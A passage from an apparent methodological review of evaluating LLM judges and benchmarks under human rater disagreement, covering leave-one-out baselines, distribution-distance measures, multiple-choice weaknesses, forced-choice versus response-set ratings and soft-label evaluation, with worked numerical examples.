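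The published percentages for MNLI and SNLI are detailed enough to calculate a fairer comparison, which leaves out each of the five raters in turn and sorts the items by how far the other four agree. On MNLI, all five raters agreed on 58% of items, so the other four are always unanimous there. Another 25% split four to one, and on these the other four are unanimous only when the dissenter is left out, which happens a fifth of the time and adds 5%. The other four are therefore unanimous in 63% of cases, and the rater left out agrees with them in 58 of those 63, or 92%. Sonnet's 89% and 78% on the same two groups, weighted 58 to 5, average 88%.

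| Agreement with the majority of the other four | Person left out, MNLI | Sonnet, MNLI | Person left out, SNLI | Sonnet, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other four were unanimous | 92% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| The other four split three to one | 76% | 74% | 79% | 73% |

On unanimous items, Sonnet's gap to a person shrinks from 11 points to 4 on MNLI and from 20 to 11 on SNLI. The warning in *Beyond Correlation* still holds, because Sonnet was worse than a person even on clear items and the overall alpha for MNLI did not show this. But selection accounted for about half or more of the original gap.

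### Is human agreement a ceiling?

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between raters is roughly the upper limit on a classifier's performance. This limit does not apply when the classifier predicts a combined rating, which is steadier than any one person's.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate if all raters are equally reliable. If two people's scores have a correlation of r, a new person's scores should have the following correlation with the average of k people:

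√k × r ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

For *M-GATE*, r is about 0.71 and k is 3, so a fourth person would be expected to achieve 0.79. The judges' 0.78 is no better than that, and reaching it required averaging three judges.

The judge can also keep its advantage after this correction. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts was 0.715, while the correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158. By the same formula, a new expert's correlation with that average would be only about 0.34, so the judge probably did track the consensus better than a typical expert.

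*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the LLM judge or that rater is closer to the others. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half of the raters, with an allowance for being cheaper. With a plain prompt, none of six models passed on SummEval or MT-Bench. In smaller samples from SummEval, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat more than half of the raters on average when the prompt included four scored examples. The researchers attribute this to the models using the scale more like people did after seeing the examples.

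The test rewards compromise. Suppose a judge gives Summary A its mean score, 3.67. The table shows the typical distance (the root mean square) from the scores of the two remaining raters:

| Rater left out | Distance of that rater | Distance of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (5) | 2.24 | 1.20 |
| Ben (4) | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Carla (2) | 2.55 | 0.97 |

The judge beats all three people with a score that none of them gave. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on their test always gives the mean rating, or the majority vote if the ratings are labels. Passing the test is good evidence that a judge can replace a rater when the researcher wants a consensus, but not when the researcher wants Carla's own view.

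A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to rate every item. It replaces one human rating per item with the judge's and checks whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. In the main experiment, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. On SummEval, alpha was 0.60 among people and 0.65 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person. In simulations, a random judge could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, much as the coin beat Ana and Carla, so the researchers recommend the test only for data with an alpha of at least 0.2.

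A judge that raises alpha is a problem for researchers who want to preserve disagreement, so Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that also fails a judge for making the ratings too consistent. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, which for SummEval is 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04. Gemini's gain of 0.05 exceeds this margin, so Gemini would probably fail.

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treats one group's ratings of machine translations as correct and compares both metrics and other groups of people with that standard. No rater belonged to more than one group. Metrics often ranked level with the people or above them, but the researchers give good reasons not to call this human parity. On one test set, a metric that assessed only fluency ranked systems as well as a group of people did, which suggests that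 the test was too easy. A metric may also outrank people because it reproduces the habits of the particular raters whose scores count as correct.

### Comparing distributions instead of single scores

All these tests except the stricter version of the *AltRA-Test* reward a judge for finding the consensus. Elangovan and colleagues also propose a measure that uses every human rating. It relies on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Three ratings are too few to give a reliable distribution for one summary, so the researchers pool summaries:

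1. Sort the summaries into bins by their median human score.
2. In each bin, calculate the share of human ratings at each score, H, and the share of machine ratings at each score, M.
3. Calculate the divergence between H and M.
4. Average the results, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the summaries.

With Q as the average of H and M, the divergence in one bin is

JS = ½ × Σ H × log₂(H ÷ Q) + ½ × Σ M × log₂(M ÷ Q)

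where Σ means adding up over all the scores (a score with a share of 0 adds nothing).

Summaries A and B both have a median of 4, so they share a bin. Suppose a judge gives both of them a 4 every time:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share, H | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Judge's share, M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average, Q | 1/12 | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The human sum is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.333. The judge's sum is log₂(1 ÷ 2/3) = 0.585. The average of the two is a divergence of 0.459. The very bad third summary has its own bin, and if the judge also always gives it a 1, the divergence there is 0. The final score is ⅔ × 0.459 + ⅓ × 0 = 0.31. This judge matches the human median on all three summaries, so it would look perfect in a comparison with medians. Its binned divergence is above 0 because it missed the spread of opinion about A and B.

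Unlike the printed formula, the code published with the paper uses natural logarithms and takes the square root of the divergence in each bin, which would give 0.38 here. The highest possible score is 1 with the formula and 0.83 with the code, so a reader needs to know which version produced a result.

Pooling also hides errors on individual summaries. Suppose people give summary A the scores 5, 4 and 2 and summary B the scores 3, 4 and 5. The judge scores each summary three times and gives A's scores to B and B's scores to A. The pooled shares are identical, so the divergence is 0, even though the judge has confused the two summaries. Elangovan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if everyone gives a summary a 1 and the judge gives it a 4, the error may not be noticeable in a large bin. A judge can also achieve a low divergence by assigning scores at random in the right proportions.

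The score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Mistral scored 0.31 for relevance on SummEval, but a second group of experts would not have scored 0 either, because the first group's ratings determined the bins.

### What a sound report contains

Elangovan and colleagues recommend separate results for each level of human agreement, several kinds of statistic, and charts of the ratings themselves. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of the patterns in the disagreement. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a report on a metric's reliability should include:

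- **The task.** The report should state whether the metric is meant to rank systems or score single texts, and give the number of systems, texts and raters per text.
- **The calculation.** Readers need to know how the researchers combined the ratings and treated ties, and how uncertain the result is.
- **Results by level of human agreement.** Each group needs its size and its range of scores, because a narrow range lowers a correlation by itself. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), correlations between people and judges were at most 0.41 on items that people had all scored high and at least 0.78 on the rest. The researchers warn that the lack of variation could explain some of this difference.
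- **A fair human baseline.** It should come from a person whose ratings did not help to select the items or form the target.
- **The distribution of scores.** A chart of human and machine ratings would reveal a judge that never gives a 5.
- **Agreement with each rater.** *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports its judge's agreement with each of five experts, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 (kappa). If a judge agreed closely with Ana and hardly at all with Carla, an average would conceal it.

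## Does a fixed list of answers remove the difficulty?

Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty of scoring open-ended text by using a fixed list of answers, but such a list can restrict the model or the rater. A multiple-choice test restricts the model, which might pick the best of four summaries instead of writing one. A forced choice restricts the rater. If the form asks whether Summary A is relevant, Ben has to answer yes or no even if he could defend either answer. Each restriction can occur without the other. In SummEval, for example, the systems wrote freely, but the raters had to choose one number from 1 to 5.

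### Recognising a good answer

A multiple-choice question has one correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that this format should not be the standard way to test language models. Picking the best option shows that a model can recognise a good answer, but most people use language models to write. By their estimate, only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, 71% of the tasks were multiple choice. Balepur and colleagues also cite research in which models were inconsistent between recognising good answers and writing them, so multiple-choice scores may not show how well a model writes.

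Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference formally. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A test of writing asks whether the model's response belongs to A. A multiple-choice test takes one member of A, adds some wrong answers and asks whether the model can tell them apart. This can be much easier, and sometimes it doesn't even require the question. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone:

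| Benchmark | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Correct and incorrect options must therefore differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. The problem is probably worse when a language model writes the incorrect options, as GPT-4 Turbo did for many of those in MMLU-Pro. Qwen3-4B was specially trained to find these differences, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models exploit them when they can see the question. Without that training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the rate for guessing.

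### When people prefer a "wrong" answer

Balepur and colleagues' other main objection is that a single correct option misrepresents subjective questions. Their evidence comes from *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur and colleagues, 2024), which studied 250 questions from two benchmarks about everyday situations. In one question, Ash retook a failed test and "redeemed themselves", and the options for how Ash will feel are relieved, accomplished and proud.

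The researchers showed people one option at a time and asked how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated two options for the same question. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the benchmark lists "accomplished" as the correct answer.

In 22.4% of the questions, people gave the highest average rating to an option marked wrong in the benchmark. Each average came from only five ratings, so some of these mismatches must be due to chance. But when the researchers read these questions, they found a visible fault in all but a few. Most often, the question was ambiguous or an option didn't fit it. They found far fewer faults in an equal number of questions where the ratings and the benchmark agreed.

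Palta and colleagues also asked people to choose one answer while seeing all the options. This time the majority agreed with the benchmark on more than 87% of questions. Seeing the options together may help people notice a real difference between them, or it may help them guess what the question's author had in mind. In either case, the answer that looks clearly best on a list can be just one of several that people would accept.

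On one benchmark, nine language models, including GPT-4, averaged 54% on these problematic questions and 84% on the unproblematic ones. People's accuracy was also lower on the problematic questions, at 71% compared with 94%. A model that gets such questions wrong may lack common sense, or it may have given an answer that most people find more plausible than the official one.

One remedy is to accept more than one answer. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) describe a model that must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might read the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader might know it as a slur from the Second World War. Both yes and no are then correct, and the researchers would give the model credit for either. In a simulation,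 scoring against a single gold label underestimated performance, and the underestimate grew as more items had several correct answers.

Finding every correct answer to every question is expensive, so Guerdan and colleagues propose calculating a range for the model's true score. Suppose a model gives the official answer to 70 out of 100 four-option questions, and checking a sample suggests that 20 of the 100 have more than one correct answer. If the official answer is always correct, the true score is at least 70. It is at most 90, which would mean the model missed the official answer on all 20 of those questions but gave another correct answer each time. If the evaluator also knows which questions have more than one correct answer, and the model missed the official answer on only eight of them, the range narrows to between 70 and 78.

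With this correction, a question for which both yes and no are correct can't distinguish good models from bad ones, because no model can get it wrong. The correction also requires a list of possible answers short enough to check, which is why Guerdan and colleagues exclude summarisation and other open-ended tasks from their framework.

### From writing a summary to picking one

Suppose an examiner turns the swimming-pool article into a multiple-choice question: "Which summary is best?" The options are Summary A, Summary B and two summaries with false numbers. Ana, Ben and Carla would all reject the false ones. Ana would choose A, Carla would choose B, and Ben could choose either. If the examiner has set A as the correct answer, Carla gets the question wrong because she wanted to read about the children.

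The examiner could avoid the dispute by replacing B with another false summary. All three readers would then choose A. But with only one accurate option, the question would test whether the model can check a summary against the article, and no longer which facts a summary should include. Testing this is useful, but it is also the part of the task on which people already tend to agree.

Neither version shows how the model would write its own summary of the article. A model that correctly picks A might write a summary that is three times as long, leaves out the vote or invents a quotation from the mayor. It might also write a better summary than any on the list, such as one that mentions the closure, the vote and the petition. Its score can't reflect this, because the examiner has already chosen the facts, length and wording of every option.

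### Opinions on a questionnaire and in free text

The same loss affects attempts to measure models' opinions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the four. The researchers found that models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Answers also varied with the wording of the instruction to choose and with paraphrases of the statements, and they changed again when models could respond in open-ended text.

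Suppose a questionnaire asks a model whether the council was right to close the swimming pool. The model answers "agree" when told to choose, but when a resident asks for its view, it might explain the repair bill and the effect on the swimming club without taking a side. The questionnaire then records an opinion that the resident would never see. Conversely, a model that chooses a neutral option might still write paragraphs that mention only the cost.

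Evidence from 2026 suggests newer models have a related problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave. It concerns personality traits, so it is only indirect evidence about political opinions. Still, a researcher who wants to know what views a model expresses to users should examine the text it writes for them. People or an LLM judge must then decide which opinion each text expresses, and they may disagree about that too.

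### The case for multiple choice

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, so marking takes very little computation and the same answers always get the same mark. Any metric for summaries that offers this depends on someone's reference summary or on a judge's preferences. The models' answers are less dependable than the marking, because they can change when the options are reordered.

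Balepur and colleagues still consider multiple-choice questions suitable for testing reading comprehension and checking objective facts. "How many residents signed the petition?" has one answer, and a model that can't pick it from a list probably can't summarise the article reliably. But even here the score can mislead. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which people's multiple-choice scores on a passage partly reflected what they already knew about its subject.

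Multiple-choice tests also suit models that are used to choose between options, such as an LLM judge that picks the better of two summaries. The answer key is still a problem if people disagree about which summary is better.

Low cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that having a language model mark free answers against a key cost no more in practice than running the same benchmark as multiple choice. The two methods also ranked several models differently, so one can't defend multiple choice by saying that it at least ranks models correctly.

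### Free answers that still need a key

Balepur and colleagues propose two replacements from education research. The simpler one removes the options and requires a short written answer. The model must then answer "Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what?" with "energy" without seeing the word on a list. The other keeps the options but also requires the model to explain its choice. In their example, a model chooses "fuel" but explains that heat, light and sound are forms of energy. The explanation reveals knowledge that the answer alone does not. In other cases, an explanation may reveal that a correct answer was a guess.

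A short answer works for the question about heat and light because that question has one answer, and Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that short answers don't suit subjective questions. Explanations suit them better. If a model's explanation for choosing Summary A is that residents need to know the cost, Carla can dispute that priority, and an examiner could give partial credit to a good case for B. But someone has to grade the explanation, and Ana and Carla might grade it differently. A fluent explanation also may not give the real reason for the model's choice.

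Answer matching, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, deals with differences in wording:

1. The model receives the question without the options and writes an answer.
2. A second model receives the question, that answer and the correct answer.
3. The second model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

The researchers tested this on difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify. They measured agreement with the verified results using Scott's pi, which corrects for chance as alpha does.

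| Marking method | Agreement with verified results |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, matching against the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching against the correct answer | 0.98 |

Most errors in the multiple-choice test came from models choosing the correct option for problems they couldn't solve unaided. The small Qwen model marked free answers better than a judge nearly 400 times its size because it only had to recognise that two expressions were equal, while the judge had to work out whether the answer was right.

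Matching is easier when there is a correct answer to compare against, but a summary has no single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues limit the method to questions specific enough for a reader to infer the correct answer or a paraphrase of it. If the matching model received the editor's reference, it could recognise a reworded version of Summary A, but it would have to reject Summary B, which is also accurate but has a different meaning. As with ROUGE, the result would depend on whose reference the evaluator used.

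Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several correct answers where more than one exists. This would help with a question such as "Name one reason for opposing the closure", which has only a few answers, but a list of acceptable summaries of even a short article would be enormous. Their example of a hard case is a mathematical task, drawing a network that contains a loop. Countless drawings are correct, and it is simpler to look for the loop than to compare the drawing with a reference answer. An evaluator can likewise check a summary's accuracy directly, but has no equivalent check for whether it includes the right facts.

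### A multiple-choice test of literary criticism

Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) show in *KRISTEVA* how far test designers can take a fixed format in a subject where people legitimately disagree. Their benchmark covers close reading, in which a reader builds an argument about a literary text from details of its language. They accept that no interpretation is objectively correct, only more or less reasonable, and that a question could have several correct answers.

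The benchmark has 1,331 questions, which the researchers built from 49 essays that students wrote for a university literature course. They first removed essays with grades below 80%. The language model GPT-4o then extracted the students' observations to serve as correct answers, and another model, o1-preview, wrote distractors for 1,178 of the questions. Because a question could have several correct answers, the researchers asked the course instructor to check that each correct answer allowed for three less reasonable alternatives.

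This is the same solution as replacing Summary B with a false summary. It produces a usable answer key by excluding the hardest choices, those between two good interpretations. The instructor checked whether worse alternatives were possible, which doesn't guarantee that o1-preview wrote worse ones. The researchers inspected its distractors, but a strong model trying to write a plausible wrong interpretation could easily write a defensible one.

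Three experienced readers took the test, and their results suggest that the key is more secure for some questions than for others:

| Accuracy | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where a stylistic feature occurs | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Ranking features by significance | 75% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Ranking historical or cultural contexts by significance | 0% | 67% | 29% | 36% |
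| Matching features with contexts | 71% | 40% | 42% | 47% |

Everyone could find a metaphor in the text. On the questions about which feature mattered most, two of the three readers scored below the 38% expected from random guessing. The figures suggest that each reader answered only a handful of these questions, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern resembles the one for summaries, where people agree more about accuracy than about importance. The answer key for these questions comes from a student's essay, and an experienced reader may have good reasons to rank the features differently.

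This also complicates the comparison between models and human readers. Sui and colleagues report that language models scored below experienced readers on ten of the eleven types of question. That result compares the best model on each type with the best of the three readers. Compared with the readers' average, the best model scored lower on only three types and tied on one. Over the whole test, the highest-scoring model, Phi-4, got 69.7% and the readers averaged 65.6%. A model could outscore experienced critics on such a test without being a better critic if its answers were closer to the students' essays.

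### What a forced choice hides

A benchmark can let the model write freely but still limit raters to a fixed list of answers. Suppose the newspaper asks a large group of readers whether Summary A is relevant, and lets them answer only yes or no. Some readers are sure it is, and some are sure it isn't. Others, like Ben, think both answers are reasonable, because A covers the decision well but leaves out its effects.

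Guerdan and colleagues model what happens next in their work on validating LLM judges. For a yes-or-no question, a reader's response set (the answers that the reader finds reasonable) can be yes alone, no alone or both. A selection matrix then gives the probability of each forced answer for readers with each response set. Suppose a quarter of the readers who accept both answers say yes when they have to choose:

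| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of saying yes | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of saying no | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

If O is the distribution of forced answers, F the selection matrix and θ the distribution of response sets, then

O = F × θ

Now suppose that 40% of readers accept only yes, 20% accept only no and 40% accept both, and that those who accept both say yes a quarter of the time. The share who say yes is 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 and the share who say no is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so the newspaper's results show an even split.

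It would see exactly the same split if half the readers firmly believed that the summary was relevant, half firmly believed that it wasn't, and nobody accepted both:

| | Mixed group | Firmly divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 40% | 50% |
| Accept only no | 20% | 50% |
| Accept both | 40% | 0% |
| Say yes on a forced-choice form | 50% | 50% |
| Find yes reasonable | 80% | 50% |
| Find no reasonable | 60% | 50% |

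An editor would want to know whether these readers are the mixed group or the divided group, because only a fifth of the mixed group would object to calling the summary relevant, compared with half of the divided group. Adding more raters would make the 50% more precise but would not reveal the difference. A soft label, which keeps the whole distribution of forced answers, doesn't help either, because both groups produce the same distribution.

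Raters also make mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues add an error matrix, E, which gives the probability that a reader with one response set reports another through inattention. With θ now standing for the response sets that readers would report if they were careful, the equation becomes

O = F × E × θ

Suppose a tenth of the readers who accept both answers overlook the case for yes and so accept only no. The group that accepts both shrinks from 40% to 36%, and the group that accepts only no grows from 20% to 24%. The share who say yes falls to 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.49. A majority vote would now label the summary irrelevant, although 80% of careful readers would accept calling it relevant.

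For simplicity, the equation assumes that errors are equally likely for every rater and that readers with the same response set choose from it in the same way. But among people who accept both answers, members of the swimming club might usually say no and other residents yes. The model could then describe the whole readership correctly and still be wrong about both groups.

### Choosing the wrong judge

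Forced choices also affect which LLM judge a developer selects. Suppose two judges rate Summary A many times. Judge 1 has the same response sets as the mixed group of readers, but always answers yes when it accepts both answers. Judge 2 never accepts both, and answers yes half the time.

| | Readers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on a forced-choice form | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Yes in the response set | 80% | 80% | 50% |
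| No in the response set | 60% | 60% | 50% |

On the forced-choice form, Judge 2 matches the readers perfectly and Judge 1 is off by 30 points. On the response sets, Judge 1 matches the readers perfectly, while Judge 2 is 30 points too low on "yes" and 10 points too low on "no". If the newspaper publishes any summary that at least 70% of readers think can reasonably be called relevant, Judge 1 would correctly approve Summary A and Judge 2 would reject it. But a developer who relied on the forced choices would pick Judge 2.

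In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of this work, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how much such mistakes matter, using nine commercial language models and eleven rating tasks. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though a developer should usually expect a smaller loss.

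The tasks included rating summaries from SummEval. In the preprint, the researchers asked each judge to rate the same items ten times with each kind of form. They then selected judges using various measures of agreement with people, and checked how well each selected judge filtered out unsuitable texts and estimated how common a property was.

When more than one answer was reasonable, the judges differed widely in which one they gave. In the preprint, which covered eight models, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had given a negative forced answer would also have accepted a positive one. For the fluency of SummEval's summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across the judges. Two judges could therefore agree about which answers were reasonable and still give quite different forced answers.

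The experiments have an important gap on the human side. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers didn't know the raters' response sets. They reconstructed them by assuming different values for β, the probability that a rater who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the swimming-pool example, 50% of readers say no, and 30 of those 50 points come from people who accept both answers, so β is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. The share who find yes reasonable is then

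share who say yes + β × share who say no = 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8

With β at 0, everyone who says no means it and the share stays at 50%, while with β at 1 it rises to 100%. The researchers tried values in the range they had estimated for the judge models, so their results show what would happen if people were as undecided as those models. People may be more or less decided than that. The preprint's results suggest that this difference matters a good deal, because measures that compared whole distributions of forced answers did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

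### Letting raters give more than one answer

The simplest solution is to change the rating form. For a yes-or-no question, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it when they find both answers reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, so the forced answer loses no information. Without that instruction, one rater might use "maybe" for "both are reasonable" and another for "I haven't read the article closely".

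This doesn't work as well for scores from 1 to 5, which have 31 possible response sets. It is easier to let raters tick every score they consider reasonable. The evaluator can then compare the share of people who ticked each score with the judge's share. Guerdan and colleagues measure the gap by squaring the difference for each answer and adding the results. For the yes-or-no question about Summary A, Judge 1 gets 0, and Judge 2 gets 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10.

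The evaluator also has to decide what share of people must accept an answer before it counts. The newspaper's readers would classify Summary A as relevant with a threshold of 70%, but not with one of 90%. Forced-choice forms don't avoid this decision, since a majority vote sets the threshold at half and counts answers that conceal the raters' indecision.

Developers who already have forced-choice ratings needn't collect everything again. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to complete both forms for a small sample of about 100 ratings and using it to estimate the selection matrix. In their experiments, this worked almost as well as having all the response sets. A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty, though. If 50 of the 100 raters said no and 30 of those also accepted yes, the estimate of β would be 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Even if the 50% who said yes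 were known exactly, the estimated share of readers who find Summary A relevant would be 80%, give or take seven points.

If only forced choices are available, the researchers advise comparing distributions instead of majority votes. Their preprint favours Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises a judge heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, but the documentation published with the study's code recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence. The documentation also gives an example in which the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth in a standard forced-choice comparison.

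Ticking several answers may take raters more or less time than choosing one. For a yes-or-no question, it could spare Ben from agonising over a choice he doesn't think matters, but on a longer scale he has to consider every score separately. The documentation says that the effect on raters' workload needs more research.

The method covers ratings with a fixed set of options, which includes most ratings of summaries but not, for example, scores on a continuous scale from 1 to 100. The form also shows whether raters really disagree, but it doesn't reconcile readers who want different things. If Ben ticks 3 and 4 for Summary B and another rater ticks only 4, they have no real dispute because both accept 4. Ana and Carla do disagree about Summary A if Ana ticks 4 and 5 and Carla ticks only 2.

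## How is disagreement handled in classification?

To keep both Ana's and Carla's views, an evaluator needs a way to score a system against raters who disagree. Researchers have developed such methods mostly for classification.

Suppose a reader comments under a newspaper article, "Anyone who voted for this should be ashamed." Ten people judge whether the comment is offensive, and six say yes. A gold label records only the majority answer, so the evaluation would be the same if all ten had said yes.

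### Predicting the votes or the voters

In soft-label evaluation, the system gives a probability for each label, and the evaluator compares these probabilities with the distribution of human ratings, here 60% yes and 40% no. In perspectivist evaluation, the system receives the comment and information about one rater, and predicts that rater's label.

A system can predict the overall split of answers exactly and still be wrong about most of the people. For example, if six of ten people said yes, the system could predict no for four of them and yes for all four people who said no. Its predictions would split 60/40, but eight of the ten would be wrong. A system can also be right about most of the people and get the split wrong. If it has only a 60% chance of yes to go on for each person, its best prediction for every one of them is yes. Six of those predictions will be right, but together they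 give a split of 100/0.

Who the raters are can matter as much as how many chose each label. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of tweets about Brexit and immigration that six people labelled for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants to the UK and three were a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate and the control group did not. The soft label for each of these tweets is 50/50, which doesn't show that the raters split by group.

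Xu and Jurgens sort models that handle rater disagreement into families. The oldest, which go back to 1979, assume that each item has one hidden true label and use disagreement to estimate how reliable each rater is. Later models drop that assumption. Some process the text once and then produce a separate output for each rater. Others represent each rater by an embedding learned from that person's past labels, which works better with thousands of raters who have each labelled only a few items. A third group predicts the distribution of labels directly from the text, without using the raters' identities. Many models also use details such as the raters' age or gender, but Xu and Jurgens warn that a person's demographic group doesn't reliably predict how they will label a text.

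### Five ways to measure the distance

Perspectivist predictions are easy to score, because each one is either right or wrong (or, on a numerical scale, off by some number of points). Comparing two distributions is harder. In the five formulas below, H is the share of people who chose a label, M is the probability that the system gave it, and Σ means the sum over all labels. A lower score is better for all five.

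- Cross-entropy: −Σ H × log₂ M. This rewards a system for giving high probability to the labels people chose, and penalises it heavily for giving almost none to any of them.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ H × log₂(H ÷ M). This rewards the same thing, but subtracts the part of cross-entropy that comes from the people's own disagreement, so a perfect prediction scores 0.
- Jensen-Shannon distance: √(½ × KL(H, Q) + ½ × KL(M, Q)), where Q is the average of H and M. This is the square root of the divergence that Elangovan and colleagues used. It rewards overlap between the two distributions and never exceeds 1, even if the system gives a popular label no probability at all.
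- Manhattan distance: Σ |H − M|. This rewards closeness on every label and counts each percentage point of error equally.
- Wasserstein distance: Σ |H(up to k) − M(up to k)|, where H(up to k) is the share of people who gave a score of k or lower, and the sum runs over all the scores. This rewards a system for putting probability near the scores people gave, even if it misses them.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) explains KL divergence as excess surprise, meaning how much more surprising people's answers would be to someone who relied on the system's probabilities than to someone who knew the real ones.

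Now suppose one system predicts a 90/10 split on the comment and another predicts 40/60.

| Votes are 60/40 | Prediction of 90/10 | Prediction of 40/60 | Prediction of 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the majority label | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | 1.42 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| KL divergence | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
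| Wasserstein distance | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The 90/10 prediction has the correct majority label, but it is off by 30 percentage points on each label, while the 40/60 prediction is off by only 20. All five measures therefore give the 40/60 prediction a better score, even though its majority label is wrong.

The choice of measure matters more when the labels have an order, as scores from 1 to 5 do. Suppose every rater gives a text a 4, but one system predicts that they will all give it a 5 and another predicts that they will all give it a 1. Both predictions have a Manhattan distance of 2, the worst possible, because neither gives any probability to 4. The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one, so it is 1 for the prediction of 5 and 3 for the prediction of 1.

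Wasserstein distance has a weakness too, because it can give the same score to a prediction that matches half the raters and one that matches none. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, the Wasserstein distance is 2 whether the prediction is that everyone will give a 3 or that everyone will give a 5. The Manhattan distance is 2 for the unanimous 3 and 1 for the unanimous 5. Wasserstein distance also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though raters may not see them as equal.

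### The 2025 Learning with Disagreements task

The largest public test of both approaches is Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions in which research teams predict human disagreement on shared datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues ran the third edition in 2025 with four datasets:

| Dataset | What people rated | Possible answers | Items | Raters per item | Raters in total |
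|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 872 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | About 5 on average | 506 |
| Paraphrase Detection | How far two questions mean the same thing | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | One or more of the three | 500 | 4 | 4 |

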